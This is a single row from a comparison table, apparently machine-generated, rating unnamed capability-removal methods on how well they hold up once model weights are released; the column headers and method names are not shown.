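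| Survival once the weights are released | Good for facts, doubtful for skills | Poor | Similar to filtering in small models, if the developer deletes the reserved weights first | None |
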